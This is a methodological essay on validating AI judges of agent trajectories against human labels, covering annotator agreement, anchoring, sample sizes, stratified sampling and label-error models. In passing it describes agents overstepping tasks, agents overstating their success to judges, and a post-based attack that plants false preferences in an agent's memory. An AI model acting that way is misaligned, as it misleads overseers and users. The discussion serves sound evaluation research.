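Suppose every trajectory had two annotators and the discussion always chose one of their two labels. With an 11.6% disagreement rate, the average annotator would match the final label on 100 − 11.6/2, or 94.2%, of trajectories, because each disagreement would make one annotator wrong. This comparison unduly favours the annotators, because their own labels helped decide the final one. A fairer test would score another person, who had no part in producing the reference, against it exactly as the study scores the judge.

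Varying the number of annotators per trajectory also affects average pairwise agreement. Two annotators form one pair and four form six, so an average over all pairs gives more weight to trajectories with more labels. If researchers add annotators for the hard cases, that average will understate agreement on a typical trajectory.

*TRACE Bench* (2026) used seven annotators for each of 600 checklist items from role-play dialogues. Without seeing the judge's verdict or the model's name, they decided whether the model had completed the item. Agreement among the seven was 0.73 on Fleiss' κ, a version of κ for more than two raters, and the judge matched their majority on 558 items (93%).

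That amounts to 4,200 human judgments, which show how contested each item is. If the judge's 42 mismatches fall mostly on items where the annotators split four to three, it is making the kind of errors that people make. If they fall on unanimous items, the errors are specific to the judge. Majority labels alone don't distinguish these cases, so studies should publish the votes too.

Using three annotators, as in Ma and colleagues' study, is a common compromise. Three people answering a yes-or-no question always produce a majority, so they can label independently without having to discuss disagreements. With three or more possible answers, each annotator may choose a different one, leaving no majority.

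### What expertise a long record demands

More annotators don't help if none of them can recognise the error. To label a long record of tool use, a person has to understand what each call did, know the rules that applied, and notice when the agent's account of its work doesn't match the results.

*SWE-Cycle* (2026), a benchmark of agents that resolve software issues, shows how much time expert labelling can take. It used three full-time professional annotators with relevant degrees and more than two years' experience of Python. For each instance, they compared the issue description, a reference solution, the agent's changes and the execution logs. They averaged one task an hour and worked at most eight hours a day. At that rate, the 946 instances, split among the three, would take each annotator almost 40 working days. A second complete set of labels would have doubled the work, but a second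 researcher checked only 48 instances.

He et al. needed annotators with a different kind of knowledge, that of the Linux kernel, which 107 of their 300 tasks concern. Their judge must decide, among other things, whether an alert from an agent's checker points to a real defect. A competent programmer can confirm that a checker compiles and runs, but only someone who knows the kernel can decide whether a warning about, say, a missing lock is correct. The paper reports a κ of 0.85 between its judge and human labels, pooled over several kinds of decision. How well that figure validates the judge depends on whether the annotators could assess such warnings.

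Annotators without that knowledge may rely on the agent's own explanation, and so may a language model judging the same record. If the explanation is confident but wrong, both will accept it, and their shared mistake will count as agreement.

Everyday phone tasks require much less expertise. Wang and colleagues used graduate students who were experienced Android users, which seems sufficient for judging whether an agent set the right alarm. They also built a labelling tool that plays each trajectory as a video and displays the screen before and after every step. The form asks separately about success, side effects, repeated actions and whether the task was achievable, so annotators don't have to combine these in one verdict. The tool also shows the agent's reasoning, which helps annotators follow what it was trying to do but exposes them to its claims of success.

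Years of experience are only a rough guide to whether someone can do the job. A more direct check is to insert errors of the kind the study is looking for into several trajectories and see how many a prospective annotator finds. The result also gives a rough idea of how many real errors the annotators will miss.

### Authors as annotators

Researchers often label the data for their own studies. Two authors supplied all the labels for *The Helpful Agent Problem*, and Im was one of two annotators in the tau2-bench study. Authors know the labelling rule best and have good reason to read carefully, so their labels may well be more accurate than those of people hired for the task.

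Agreement between authors who act as annotators is hard to interpret. Two people who have worked on a project for months share many decisions that are not in the written guide, so they may agree almost perfectly on labels that a stranger could not reproduce from the guide alone.

Authors usually write the judge's prompt as well. If they believe that a customer who replies "sounds good" has confirmed a change, both the prompt and the labels will reflect that belief. The judge will then match the labels even if the airline would require an explicit yes. This agreement shows only that the judge follows the authors' reading of the rule.

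Authors who act as annotators also have an interest in the result. Hiding the judge's verdict and the agent's name removes much of the opportunity for bias, but some remains if styles are recognisable, as they were in Kutsyk and Zieliński's study. Their method also had a smaller lead when only the volunteers' labels were counted, though that could be chance.

Colleagues and students fall in between. Wang and colleagues' nine annotators came from the authors' institution and labelled as part of their funded research. They may have had no stake in which judge performed best, but they may well have shared the authors' assumptions about what counts as success. When authors or close colleagues do most of the labelling, someone from outside should label a random part of the sample using only the written guide. If the outsider's labels match theirs, the guide is good enough for others to use.

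### Labels from a language model

A stronger model can supply the reference labels, or break ties between annotators, for less money than people, but comparing a judge with those labels measures whether two models agree. The models may have learned from similar data and may overlook the same things, so high agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

A stronger model may also be a worse reference. Jang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 Mini as their main judge, then rescored the same 128 trajectories with five other models. The larger GPT-5.4 agreed least with the annotators (κ = 0.51). It failed 27 trajectories that the annotators had passed, and passed only one that they had failed. The other models, from three companies, had κ values between 0.67 and 0.79.

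GPT-5.4 passed 20.3% of the trajectories and the smaller model passed 39.1%. With the larger model as the reference, the researchers would have concluded that their judge was passing nearly twice as many trajectories as it should. The annotators passed about 41%, going by the paper's counts of disagreements. (One of its tables gives 35.2%, but that is lower than the pass rate of any of the four annotators, so it is probably a mistake.)

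Using a panel of models doesn't remove the problem. In Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello's audit, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast agreed with each other on more than 96% of claims. Most claims in the full set were supported, and two judges that accept nearly every claim will agree on nearly all of them. In the first annotator's sample, where Gemini had flagged about half the claims, Grok accepted 14 that the annotator considered unsupported.

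Models can still help build a human reference, for instance by pointing annotators to the steps where the database changed or flagging labels that should be rechecked. But a person has to reach the verdict, ideally before seeing any model's verdict.

### Turning several labels into one

When annotators disagree, researchers need a rule for producing a single label, and the rule can change the judge's measured agreement with the labels by several percentage points. Suppose two annotators label 100 trajectories as pass or fail and disagree on 20. On the other 80, the judge matches their shared label 72 times.

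| What happens to the 20 disputed trajectories | Judge's matches | Measured agreement |
|---|---|---|
| An adjudicator who hasn't seen the judge's verdict settles them, and sides with the judge in 10 | 82 of 100 | 82% |
| An adjudicator who has seen the verdict settles them, and sides with the judge in 15 | 87 of 100 | 87% |
| The researchers drop them | 72 of 80 | 90% |
| The judge gets credit for matching either annotator | 92 of 100 | 92% |

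The judge's verdicts are the same in every row. Dropping the disputed items removes cases that are hard for people and may be hard for the judge too. Analyzing the remaining 80 items can still be useful as a second analysis, as in Im's study, if the result for all 100 appears next to it.

Giving a judge credit for matching either annotator inflates its score the most. When two annotators disagree on a yes-or-no question, any verdict matches one of them, so the judge scores 100% on the cases where the right answer is least certain. Counting ambiguous trajectories as agreement has the same effect. Researchers should score these trajectories against an adjudicated label or report them as a separate category.

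**Majority vote** is quick and prevents one annotator from persuading the others, but it can discard violations that are easy to miss. If one of three annotators notices that the agent never asked for confirmation and the other two overlook it, the reference label will be "compliant". Validation would then credit a judge that missed the violation and count a false alarm against one that caught it. This could happen often, because most of the policy violations in Im's final reference seem to have started as one annotator's label. One remedy is to have annotators cite the step where they think a violation occurred, and have the others look at that step before the vote becomes final.

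**Discussion** handles such cases better, because the person who saw the problem can point to it. It works less well when annotators disagree about how to interpret the rule, since the more senior or persistent person may prevail. If one of the annotators also wrote the judge's prompt, the final labels may drift towards the interpretation in the prompt. Researchers should keep the original labels and record who changed their mind, so that others can see whether the changes mostly went one way.

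**Adjudication by a third person** avoids some of this pressure but gives one person a lot of influence. *TenetBench* (2026), which tests language models against professional codes of ethics in Russian, illustrates the extent of that influence. Three annotators rated each item, and an adjudicator resolved what they had left unsettled. All three annotators agreed on whether the model had violated a norm for 75% of items.

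The study also reports that 18.9% of its 660 items from harmless tasks were positive by majority vote and 13.6% by the adjudicator's labels. Those shares correspond to 125 and 90 items, so the adjudicator must have overruled at least two of the three annotators on at least 35 items. The adjudicator may have been right, perhaps because of greater expertise. But a judge that flagged 90 items would match the adjudicator's rate exactly and fall more than a quarter short of the majority-vote rate. When the choice of rule matters this much, a study should report both results.

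Correcting reference labels can introduce bias. Researchers often recheck only the trajectories where the judge and the reference label differ, and correct any labels that turn out to be wrong. With yes-or-no labels, each correction turns a mismatch into a match. Researchers don't recheck the trajectories where the judge and the annotators made the same mistake, so measured agreement can only rise. A fair check would also cover a random sample of the matches, and the reviewer should not know whether the judge and the reference label matched.

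### Annotators who see the judge's verdict first

People tend to stay close to an answer they have already been given, which psychologists call anchoring. Some studies risk this by asking annotators to check the judge's verdict. In *SWE-Cycle*, annotators ruled on whether the verdict was factually correct. For 457 of the 946 instances, they decided whether the judge or a test script was right. For the other 489, they scored the agent's work themselves on six dimensions, using the judge's rubric, and flagged cases where the judge had rated the work too high or too low or had invented something.

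Checking the judge's verdict against the logs may be quicker for an annotator than producing one from scratch, and the verdict may help them notice something they would have missed. But the resulting labels record whether an expert found enough reason to overturn the judge, which is slightly different from recording the verdict the expert would have reached alone.

Suppose the judge is wrong on 20 of 100 trajectories, and an annotator who hadn't seen its verdicts would label all 100 correctly. If the annotator sees the verdicts first and accepts 5 of the 20 errors, the judge's measured accuracy rises from 80% to 85%. A second annotator who has also seen the verdicts may accept the same errors, in which case agreement between the two annotators will be high and won't reveal the problem.

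In *SWE-Cycle*'s blind check, the second researcher found one discrepancy in the 48 instances, which suggests that careless mistakes were rare. A check like this can detect anchoring only if the second person hasn't seen the judge's verdict either. The same applies to reference labels that begin as a model's proposals, as in *AgentPolicyForge*.

Researchers can measure anchoring in their annotators by hiding the judge's verdict on a random half of the trajectories and comparing how often the annotators agree with the judge in each half. With 100 trajectories in each half, a difference of five percentage points would be hard to tell from chance. A more sensitive test is to replace some verdicts with ones the researchers know to be wrong and count how many the annotators leave unchanged.

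The simplest way to protect the reference label from the judge's influence is to have the annotator record a label before seeing the judge's verdict, then look at the verdict and revise the label if needed. The first label is the reference for measuring agreement. The revisions show where the judge found something the annotator missed, and where the verdict may have led the annotator to change a correct label.

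## Choosing how many trajectories to label, and which

Even with correct labels, a study may not be able to show how good its judge is if annotators labelled too few trajectories or the wrong ones. A hundred trajectories chosen at random are often enough to estimate how often the judge and the annotators agree, but rarely enough to estimate how many violations the judge misses, since the sample may contain only a handful of violations.

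### What ten items can show

A judge that matches the human label on nine trajectories out of ten has a measured agreement of 90%, but another ten could easily have given 70% or 100%. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true agreement rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. If the true rate were 56%, the judge would match nine or more labels only about one time in forty.

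Bu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Is it my preference?*, ran a check of this size. In the attack they study, a post on a social network for agents leads another agent to remember the attacker's preference as its own user's. To find out whether such posts look suspicious, they had GPT-5.6 Luna review five of them and five posts from a rival attack. It flagged all the rival posts and none of theirs. Two people then labelled the ten posts independently, and a third settled disagreements. They used the same procedure to label 25 tool descriptions, some written to manipulate agents, and 200 items on which a model had to decide whose preference a text expressed. The intervals below are calculated from the published percentages.

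| Judgment | Items | Agreement between two people | Judge's agreement with final labels | 95% interval for the judge | Judge's κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the post malicious? | 10 | 90% | 90% | 56–100% | 0.80 |
| Is the tool description malicious? | 25 | 92% | 88% | 69–97% | 0.69 |
| Whose preference is it? | 200 | 88.5% | 90% | 85–94% | 0.80 |

Bu and colleagues conclude that their judges are about as reliable as one human annotator. That seems fair for the 200 items, but the ten posts are too few to rule out a judge that is wrong four times in ten. One more disagreement on those posts would have lowered κ from 0.80 to about 0.60.

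The check on tool descriptions has too few real cases as well as too few items. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 5 of the 25 items and disagreed with the final human labels on three. A κ of 0.69 is then possible only if the humans flagged eight items, including those five. The model therefore missed three of eight real cases, a sensitivity of 63% (interval 24% to 91%).

### How many real cases a study needs

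Sensitivity depends only on the real cases, so researchers should plan the sample around those. The usual approximation is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

n is the number of real cases, p is the sensitivity the researchers expect, and d is the margin of error they will accept on either side. The 1.96 is the number of standard errors that gives a 95% interval. For an expected sensitivity of 80% and a margin of ten percentage points, n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² = 61.5, which rounds up to 62.

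If the behaviour occurs in 5% of trajectories, finding that many examples takes about 61.5 / 0.05 = 1,230 randomly chosen trajectories. The next table gives the figures for other margins and prevalences, still assuming a sensitivity of 80%.

| Margin | Real cases | Trajectories at 20% prevalence | At 5% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 246 | 1,230 | 4,920 | 24,590 |
| ±10 points | 62 | 310 | 1,230 | 6,150 |
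| ±15 points | 28 | 140 | 550 | 2,730 |

These figures are averages, so a random sample of 1,230 could contain anywhere from about 46 to 77 real cases. To be 95% sure of getting 62, a study should plan for about 1,500 trajectories. The professional annotators in *SWE-Cycle* worked at a pace of one task an hour. At that pace, one person would need more than 150 working days to label 1,230 trajectories.

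Fewer cases can be enough when the result is extreme. Im's basic judge passed all 11 forbidden database changes. If the 11 cases are independent, its sensitivity to such changes is probably below 29%, which is low enough to reject the judge. The strongest judge caught all 11 when it had the policy, but its true sensitivity could still be as low as 72%.

### Rare misbehaviour in a random sample

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examines coding agents that overstep a task, for example by editing unrelated files or installing packages nobody asked for. An AI judge assesses four of the study's 11 measures. Three annotators labelled 200 randomly chosen trajectories on those four measures, and the majority vote determined each label. The researchers tried three models as the judge and chose Gemini 3 Flash, which had the highest average agreement with the human labels (88.6%).

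| What the judge looks for | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Agent didn't read the required files, or read others | 96.5% | 0.85 |
| Agent didn't do what the user asked | 72.0% | 0.37 |
| Agent changed its environment unnecessarily | 92.5% | −0.01 |
| Agent used excessive resources | 93.5% | −0.02 |

Raw agreement is lowest on instruction following. Do and colleagues attribute this to the need to track every action through a long log and decide whether the combined result meets the request. However, the judge's κ is much lower on the last two behaviours, where it does no better than chance.

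The paper attributes the low κ to how rare these behaviours are. Rarity does lower κ, but the judge also did poorly on the individual cases. Only one set of counts fits the published agreement and κ values for all three models. In that set, the annotators found one unnecessary change to the environment and three cases of excessive resource use in the 200 trajectories.

| Judge | Environment: flags | Environment: real cases caught | Resources: flags | Resources: real cases caught |
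|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 0 of 1 | 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 0 of 1 | 1 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51 | 0 of 1 | 105 | 2 of 3 |

Gemini 3 Flash missed all four real cases, and none of its 24 flags matched the human labels. A program that never flagged anything would have agreed with the annotators 99.5% of the time on the environment and 98.5% on resources, more often than any of the three models did.

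Four cases are too few to show that the judge usually misses violations. The false alarms are stronger evidence, because if even a quarter of the judge's environment flags were correct, 14 wrong ones in a row would occur less than 2% of the time. Some of the mismatch on resources may arise because the annotators had to answer "no" in ambiguous cases, while the judge's prompt has no such rule.

This matters for the paper's claim that agents silently compromised the environment in up to 53% of cases. That figure comes from 200 runs of one agent, with one model, on one type of task. The main experiment has about 10,000 runs, so if the labelled sample was drawn evenly from all of them, it included only about four of those 200. Labelling 60 of the 200 would have tested the claim directly.

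### Sampling where the cases are

Stratified sampling means dividing the trajectories into groups and deciding how many to label from each. It saves the most labelling when researchers can rule out real cases in one of the groups. For example, an agent can't make a forbidden cancellation without calling the cancellation tool, and a program can find every trajectory with such a call. If a fifth of trajectories contain the call and 5% of all trajectories are real cases, then 25% of that fifth are real cases. The researchers would then need about 250 labels to find 62 real cases, instead of 1,230.

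Most filters miss some cases. Suppose a keyword search splits 10,000 trajectories into 1,000 that look risky and 9,000 that don't, and annotators label some from each group.

| | Risky | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Labelled | 200 | 300 |
| Trajectories that each labelled one represents | 5 | 30 |
| Real cases found | 80 | 3 |
| Real cases the judge caught | 72 | 1 |

Pooling the two groups gives a sensitivity of 73/83, or 88%, but it overweights the risky trajectories, where the judge does well. To correct for that, the researchers multiply each case by the number of trajectories it represents. This gives an estimated 80 × 5 + 3 × 30 = 490 real cases, of which the judge caught 72 × 5 + 1 × 30 = 390, or 80%. Agreement, specificity and prevalence need the same weights, which is why Im weighted the 120 labelled episodes.

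Weighting removes the bias but not the uncertainty. The three cases in the second group represent nearly a fifth of all violations, and if the judge had caught one more of them, the estimate would have risen by six points. The margin of error is about 15 points, hardly better than the 16 points from 500 randomly chosen trajectories. A filter therefore saves few labels unless it catches nearly all the violations. Combining several detectors, such as a search for risky tool calls and two judges from different companies, should leave fewer violations in the second group.

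When a behaviour occurs in 1% of runs or fewer, finding enough natural cases to label may be too expensive. Researchers can then write violations into ordinary trajectories or set up tasks that provoke them. This produces as many cases as they want, but the cases may be more obvious than natural ones, so researchers should report the judge's sensitivity on them separately.

### When the judge's verdicts define the strata

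The easiest way to find likely violations is to take the trajectories the judge flagged. If annotators label only those, they can estimate the judge's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) but not its sensitivity, because they never see the violations it missed.

Adding an equal number of unflagged trajectories helps, but it makes the result easy to misread. Suppose a judge flags 500 of 10,000 trajectories. Annotators label 100 of the flagged trajectories and find 80 violations, and label 100 of the unflagged ones and find 2. The judge seems to have caught 80 of 82 violations, or 98%.

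However, the 100 unflagged trajectories represent 9,500, so if 2 of the 100 are violations, the judge missed about 190. It caught about 400 (80% of the 500 it flagged), which makes its sensitivity 400/590, or 68%. This estimate is very uncertain, because the interval for 2 in 100 runs from about 0.2% to 7%, which puts the sensitivity anywhere from 37% to 95%. Even if none of the 100 were violations, the judge could still be missing nearly half of all violations.

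Most of the labels in such a study should therefore go to unflagged trajectories, unless precision is the main question. The researchers should also record each trajectory's chance of selection. If they later test another judge on the same labels, they will need to apply the original weights to its results, because the first judge's verdicts determined which trajectories annotators saw.

### Balanced samples and deployment

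A sample with equal numbers of violations and non-violations is an efficient way to measure both sensitivity and specificity. The other statistics calculated from it don't apply to normal use, where violations are rarer. The table shows a judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% in both the balanced sample and normal use.

| | Balanced sample | 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 87.5% | 94.3% |
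| κ | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Precision | 94% | 46% |
| F1 (combines precision and sensitivity) | 0.86 | 0.58 |

A team that expected 94% of flags to be correct would find that more than half were false alarms. Errors in the human labels distort these figures further when violations are rare.

*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that work alongside simulated people. It sets out a stratified audit of its judge, with 600 items for six kinds of judgment, spread across domains and event types where possible. Two people label each item independently, and a third settles disagreements.

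| What the judge decides | Items |
|---|---|
| Whether the outcome meets a stated requirement | 120 |
| How good a clarifying question is | 90 |
| Whether the agent used a person's feedback | 90 |
| Whether a request for approval was justified | 60 |
| Whether an action was safe | 120 |
| Whether a participant took the initiative | 120 |

Wu and colleagues call this an audit plan and report no results from it, so it is not evidence that the judge is accurate. They did complete a separate check, in which three people reviewed whether each of 79 test scenarios was realistic and workable, and 91.1% passed. That check did not assess whether the judge's verdicts were right.

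The plan is still a useful model because it balances safe and unsafe actions, so the more common answer doesn't dominate accuracy. If half of the 120 actions are unsafe, those 60 are almost enough to estimate sensitivity to within ten percentage points. But researchers have to select the actions before anyone has labelled them, so they need a provisional verdict on each one. If the judge provides those verdicts, the sample contains 60 flagged actions rather than 60 unsafe ones, and researchers have to weight the results. The plan also includes an F1 score for unsafe actions, which would be higher on a balanced sample than in normal use.

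The 60 safe actions raise a different problem, because *HAS-Bench* counts a run as safe only if every action in it is safe. Even if the judge labels all 60 correctly, its true specificity could be as low as 94%. At that specificity, and with independent errors, it would pass only 0.94³⁰, or about 16%, of runs that consist of 30 safe actions.

### Repeated runs of the same task

The intervals so far assume that each trajectory provides independent evidence, but repeated runs of one task are not independent. If a judge misreads a task's clause about refunds, it will probably make the same mistake every time the agent attempts that task.

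A quantity called the design effect measures how much information this costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of labelled runs per task, and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same task in whether the judge matches the human label. With ten runs of each of 20 tasks and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 200 runs give about as much information as 36 independent ones. If the judge matches the human label 90% of the time, the margin of error is about 10 points, compared with about 4 for 200 independent runs.

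Researchers rarely know ρ, but they can get a suitable interval by resampling tasks, which is a form of bootstrap. They draw 20 tasks at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and keep all the labelled trajectories from each task drawn. They then recalculate the judge's agreement, using any sampling weights, and repeat the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. It would be too narrow if they resampled individual trajectories instead, and it can also be too narrow when there are only a few tasks.

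Wu and colleagues resample tasks to compute confidence intervals for the agents' performance. When they compare two levels of human involvement, they resample both runs of a task together, so a hard task affects both sides of the comparison.

Items can also be related even if they aren't repeated runs. Bu and colleagues' five attack posts all follow one template, with a different tool and topic filled in each time. A reviewer that accepts one will probably accept the others. The ten-item check therefore provides less information than ten unrelated posts would, and the true uncertainty is probably wider than the 56% to 100% interval.

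With a fixed number of labels, it is usually better to label one run from each of many tasks than many runs from a few. Im's 2,160 episodes come from only 90 tasks, so any sample of more than 90 episodes must repeat at least one task. Resampling should also keep runs of the same task by different agents together, because the customer's request or the policy often makes them hard to judge.

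## How errors in human labels change a judge's measured accuracy

A confidence interval accounts for chance in which trajectories a study sampled, but not for wrong labels. If an annotator misreads a trajectory that the judge read correctly, the study counts an error against the judge. If both misread it in the same way, the study counts the judge as correct. To tell which effect is larger, the study needs some way to estimate the annotators' errors, even if it adds annotators or improves its sample.

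### When the errors are independent

Suppose half of the trajectories contain a violation. An annotator labels 90% of them correctly and a judge 95%, and each is as accurate on violations as on non-violations. Their errors are independent, so the judge is no more likely to be wrong on trajectories that the annotator got wrong. With a yes-or-no label, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

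agreement = 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

The judge and the human labellers both answer "yes" half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 and κ is 0.72. Anyone who takes the labels as correct will conclude that the judge is wrong on 14% of trajectories, when the real figure is 5%.

If three such annotators label every trajectory independently and the majority label becomes the reference, the reference is correct when at least two of them are, which has probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972. The same judge's measured accuracy is then 92.5%.

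| Reference | Accuracy of the reference | Judge's measured agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 90% | 86% | 0.72 |
| Majority of three | 97.2% | 92.5% | 0.85 |
| Majority of five | 99.1% | 94.2% | 0.88 |

The same judge may get a κ of 0.72 in one paper and 0.85 in another only because the papers used different numbers of annotators. Label errors of this kind also shrink the differences between judges. Measured against the single annotator, judges with true accuracies of 95% and 85% score 86% and 78%, so the gap between them falls from 10 points to 8, but their order stays correct.

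Two of these annotators would agree on only 82% of trajectories, which is one reason to compare a judge with human–human agreement rather than with 100%. Agreement can also be used to estimate accuracy. If two annotators both have accuracy a, they agree on a² + (1 − a)² of the items. The 88.4% agreement between Wang and colleagues' annotators therefore implies an accuracy of about 94%. Their accuracy would be lower if they tended to make the same mistakes, because they would then agree on many trajectories that both got wrong.

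### When violations are rare

Label errors do much more damage when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 5% of 10,000 trajectories contain a violation, and an annotator has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity.

| | Annotator flags | Annotator does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| No violation | 190 | 9,310 | 9,500 |
| Total | 640 | 9,360 | 10,000 |

A perfect judge flags exactly the 500 violations. The annotator flagged 640 trajectories, and the judge flagged 450 of those, so its measured sensitivity is 450/640, or 70%. The study would report that the judge misses 30% of violations, even though the 190 trajectories counted as misses were not violations. The judge still agrees with the labels on 97.6% of trajectories, so the agreement rate would not reveal the problem.

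A perfect judge's measured sensitivity falls below 100% because of the annotator's false flags, not the misses. If the annotator missed a tenth of the violations but never flagged a compliant trajectory, the judge's measured sensitivity would still be 100%. Hui and Walter (1980) state in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* that, for medical tests in general, false positives in the standard test make the new test seem to miss more cases, and false negatives make it seem to raise more false alarms. Which effect matters more depends on prevalence.

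| Prevalence | Perfect judge's measured sensitivity | Perfect judge's measured specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 91% |
| 20% | 92% | 98% |
| 5% | 70% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 31% | 99.9% |

Stratified sampling doesn't prevent annotators' false flags from distorting a judge's measured accuracy. If annotators with 98% specificity label 300 trajectories from a low-risk group, they will wrongly flag about six. If each labelled trajectory has a weight of 30, those six count as 180 violations that never happened, and the judge appears to have missed most of them.

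It is therefore worth having a second annotator independently label every trajectory the first one flagged, and counting a violation only if both flag it. In the example, this leaves 405 real violations and about 4 false ones, and the perfect judge's measured sensitivity rises to 99%. But 45 more real violations drop out of the reference. The judge's flags on them now count as false alarms, so its measured precision falls from 90% to 81%.

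### When the judge makes the same mistakes

Errors in human labels usually make a good judge look worse than it is if they are independent of the judge's errors, and better if the judge shares them. Suppose the annotator and the judge each miss 20 of 100 violations, and neither raises any false alarms. The judge's true sensitivity is 80%, but its measured sensitivity depends on how many violations they both missed.

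| Overlap between the misses | Violations the annotator flags | Of those, flagged by the judge | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| What chance would produce | 80 | 64 | 80% |
| Complete | 80 | 80 | 100% |

In the last row the judge matches every label, and κ is 1.

Annotators and judges probably make some of the same errors, since a truncated record or a false claim by the agent can mislead both. Chew and Williams (2026) simulated labelling errors in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, giving each item one source of difficulty that affected both people and machines, one that affected only people and one that affected only machines. That seems realistic for trajectories too, though how much of the difficulty is shared will vary from study to study.

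AI judges can often be wrong on the same items. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine judges in a panel were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. Putting that into the formula for repeated runs gives a design effect of 1 + 8 × 0.391 = 4.13, so the paper counts the panel as 9/4.13, or 2.2, independent judges. Some of the 51 items may have wrong reference labels, because nine correct judges would all be marked wrong on a mislabelled item. The result covers only models, so it doesn't show how often AI judges and people are wrong on the same items.

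Shared errors can even reverse the ranking of two judges. A judge with 95% accuracy and independent errors scores 86% against the annotator with 90% accuracy, while a judge with 90% accuracy that makes exactly the annotator's mistakes scores 100%. A study that picks its judge by agreement with this annotator would pick the worse one. The risk is greatest when the annotators also wrote the judge's prompt or saw a model's verdict before giving their own.

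### Why more labels don't help

With 10,000 labelled trajectories, the 95% interval around the measured agreement of 86% would run from 85.3% to 86.7%, which is narrow but excludes the judge's true accuracy of 95%. A larger sample would not fix this, because different combinations of human and judge accuracy can produce exactly the same table of labels and verdicts. In each row below, the human and the judge both flag 43% of trajectories, neither flags another 43%, and each kind of mismatch accounts for 7%.

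| Annotator's accuracy | Judge's accuracy | Measured agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86% | 86% |
| 95% | 90% | 86% |
| 90% | 95% | 86% |
| 86% | 100% | 86% |

Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, explain why two raters' labels alone can't determine how accurate each rater is. Two raters giving yes-or-no labels produce a table with four cells. The cells must add up to 100%, so they supply only three independent numbers, but there are five unknowns: the prevalence, and the sensitivity and specificity of each rater. Labelling more trajectories makes the three numbers more precise but doesn't add a fourth, so a study has to add a different kind of information to estimate all five unknowns.

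### Adding a third rater

Three raters can produce eight combinations of answers, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the prevalence and two error rates per rater. If the raters' errors are independent, researchers can estimate all seven unknowns without knowing the true status of any item.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a way to do this for patient records. One of their data sets, according to Walter and Irwig, came from five anaesthetists who rated the same patients' fitness for surgery. Applied to trajectories, the calculation works as follows:

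1. Give each trajectory a provisional probability of being a violation, such as the share of raters who flagged it.
2. Use those probabilities to estimate the prevalence and each rater's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate each trajectory's probability, so that accurate raters count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

Walter and Irwig applied the same model to three readers who looked for a thickened lung lining on the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers. They also calculated each reader's error rates by treating the majority vote as the truth.

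| Share of real cases missed | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote as the truth | 14.5% | 25.0% | 15.8% |
| Model's estimate | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
| Standard error of the model's estimate | 11.2 points | 17.1 points | 11.9 points |

Scoring readers against the majority vote makes them all look better, partly because each reader's own vote helps decide the majority. But the model's estimates are very imprecise, because only about 90 of the 1,692 men had the condition. For the first reader, the interval runs from about 2% to 45%.

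Two annotators and a judge also count as three raters, so many validation studies already have the right kind of data, but few have enough of it. Im's 120 episodes, for example, include 37 policy violations, which would give even less precise estimates than the X-ray data.

The requirement that raters make errors independently is harder to meet. Suppose 100 of 1,000 trajectories are violations, two annotators both miss the same 20, and a perfect judge flags all 100. Because the annotators always agree, they appear perfect under the model, and the judge appears to have raised 20 false alarms. Three raters give only as many numbers as the model has unknowns, so the independence assumption can't be tested. Four raters give 15 numbers for nine unknowns, so the model's fit can be checked, although Walter and Irwig warn that this check may have little power and can fail for reasons other than dependent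 errors.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) argues that shared training data and model families make the classical independence assumption doubtful for panels of models. This makes it risky to add extra judges just to reach the required number of raters. If three models share a mistake that one annotator avoids, the calculation will probably attribute the error to the annotator.

Egami and Shin (2026) relax the assumption in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*. Their method needs three or more imperfect labels whose errors are independent among items with the same true label and similar observed features, such as length or complexity. Long trajectories can then be hard for every rater without biasing the result. They also suggest using models from different families and varying the prompts. The method wouldn't help if every rater failed for a reason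 that no recorded feature captures, such as a missing log entry.

### Comparing two groups of trajectories

Hui and Walter need only two raters because they use two groups in which the behaviour is not equally common. Each group gives three independent numbers, for a total of six. If each rater's error rates are the same in both groups, these six numbers are enough to estimate the six unknowns, which are two error rates for each rater and the prevalence in each group. The method works because the raters' disagreements come mostly from false alarms where the behaviour is rare and mostly from misses where it is common.

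Their example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, among 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium. The estimated prevalence was 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium.

| | Mantoux | Tine |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| False negative rate | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| False negative rate among patients with a positive culture | 3.0% | 3.3% |

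The last row comes from an earlier study of 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, and its results agree well with the estimates.

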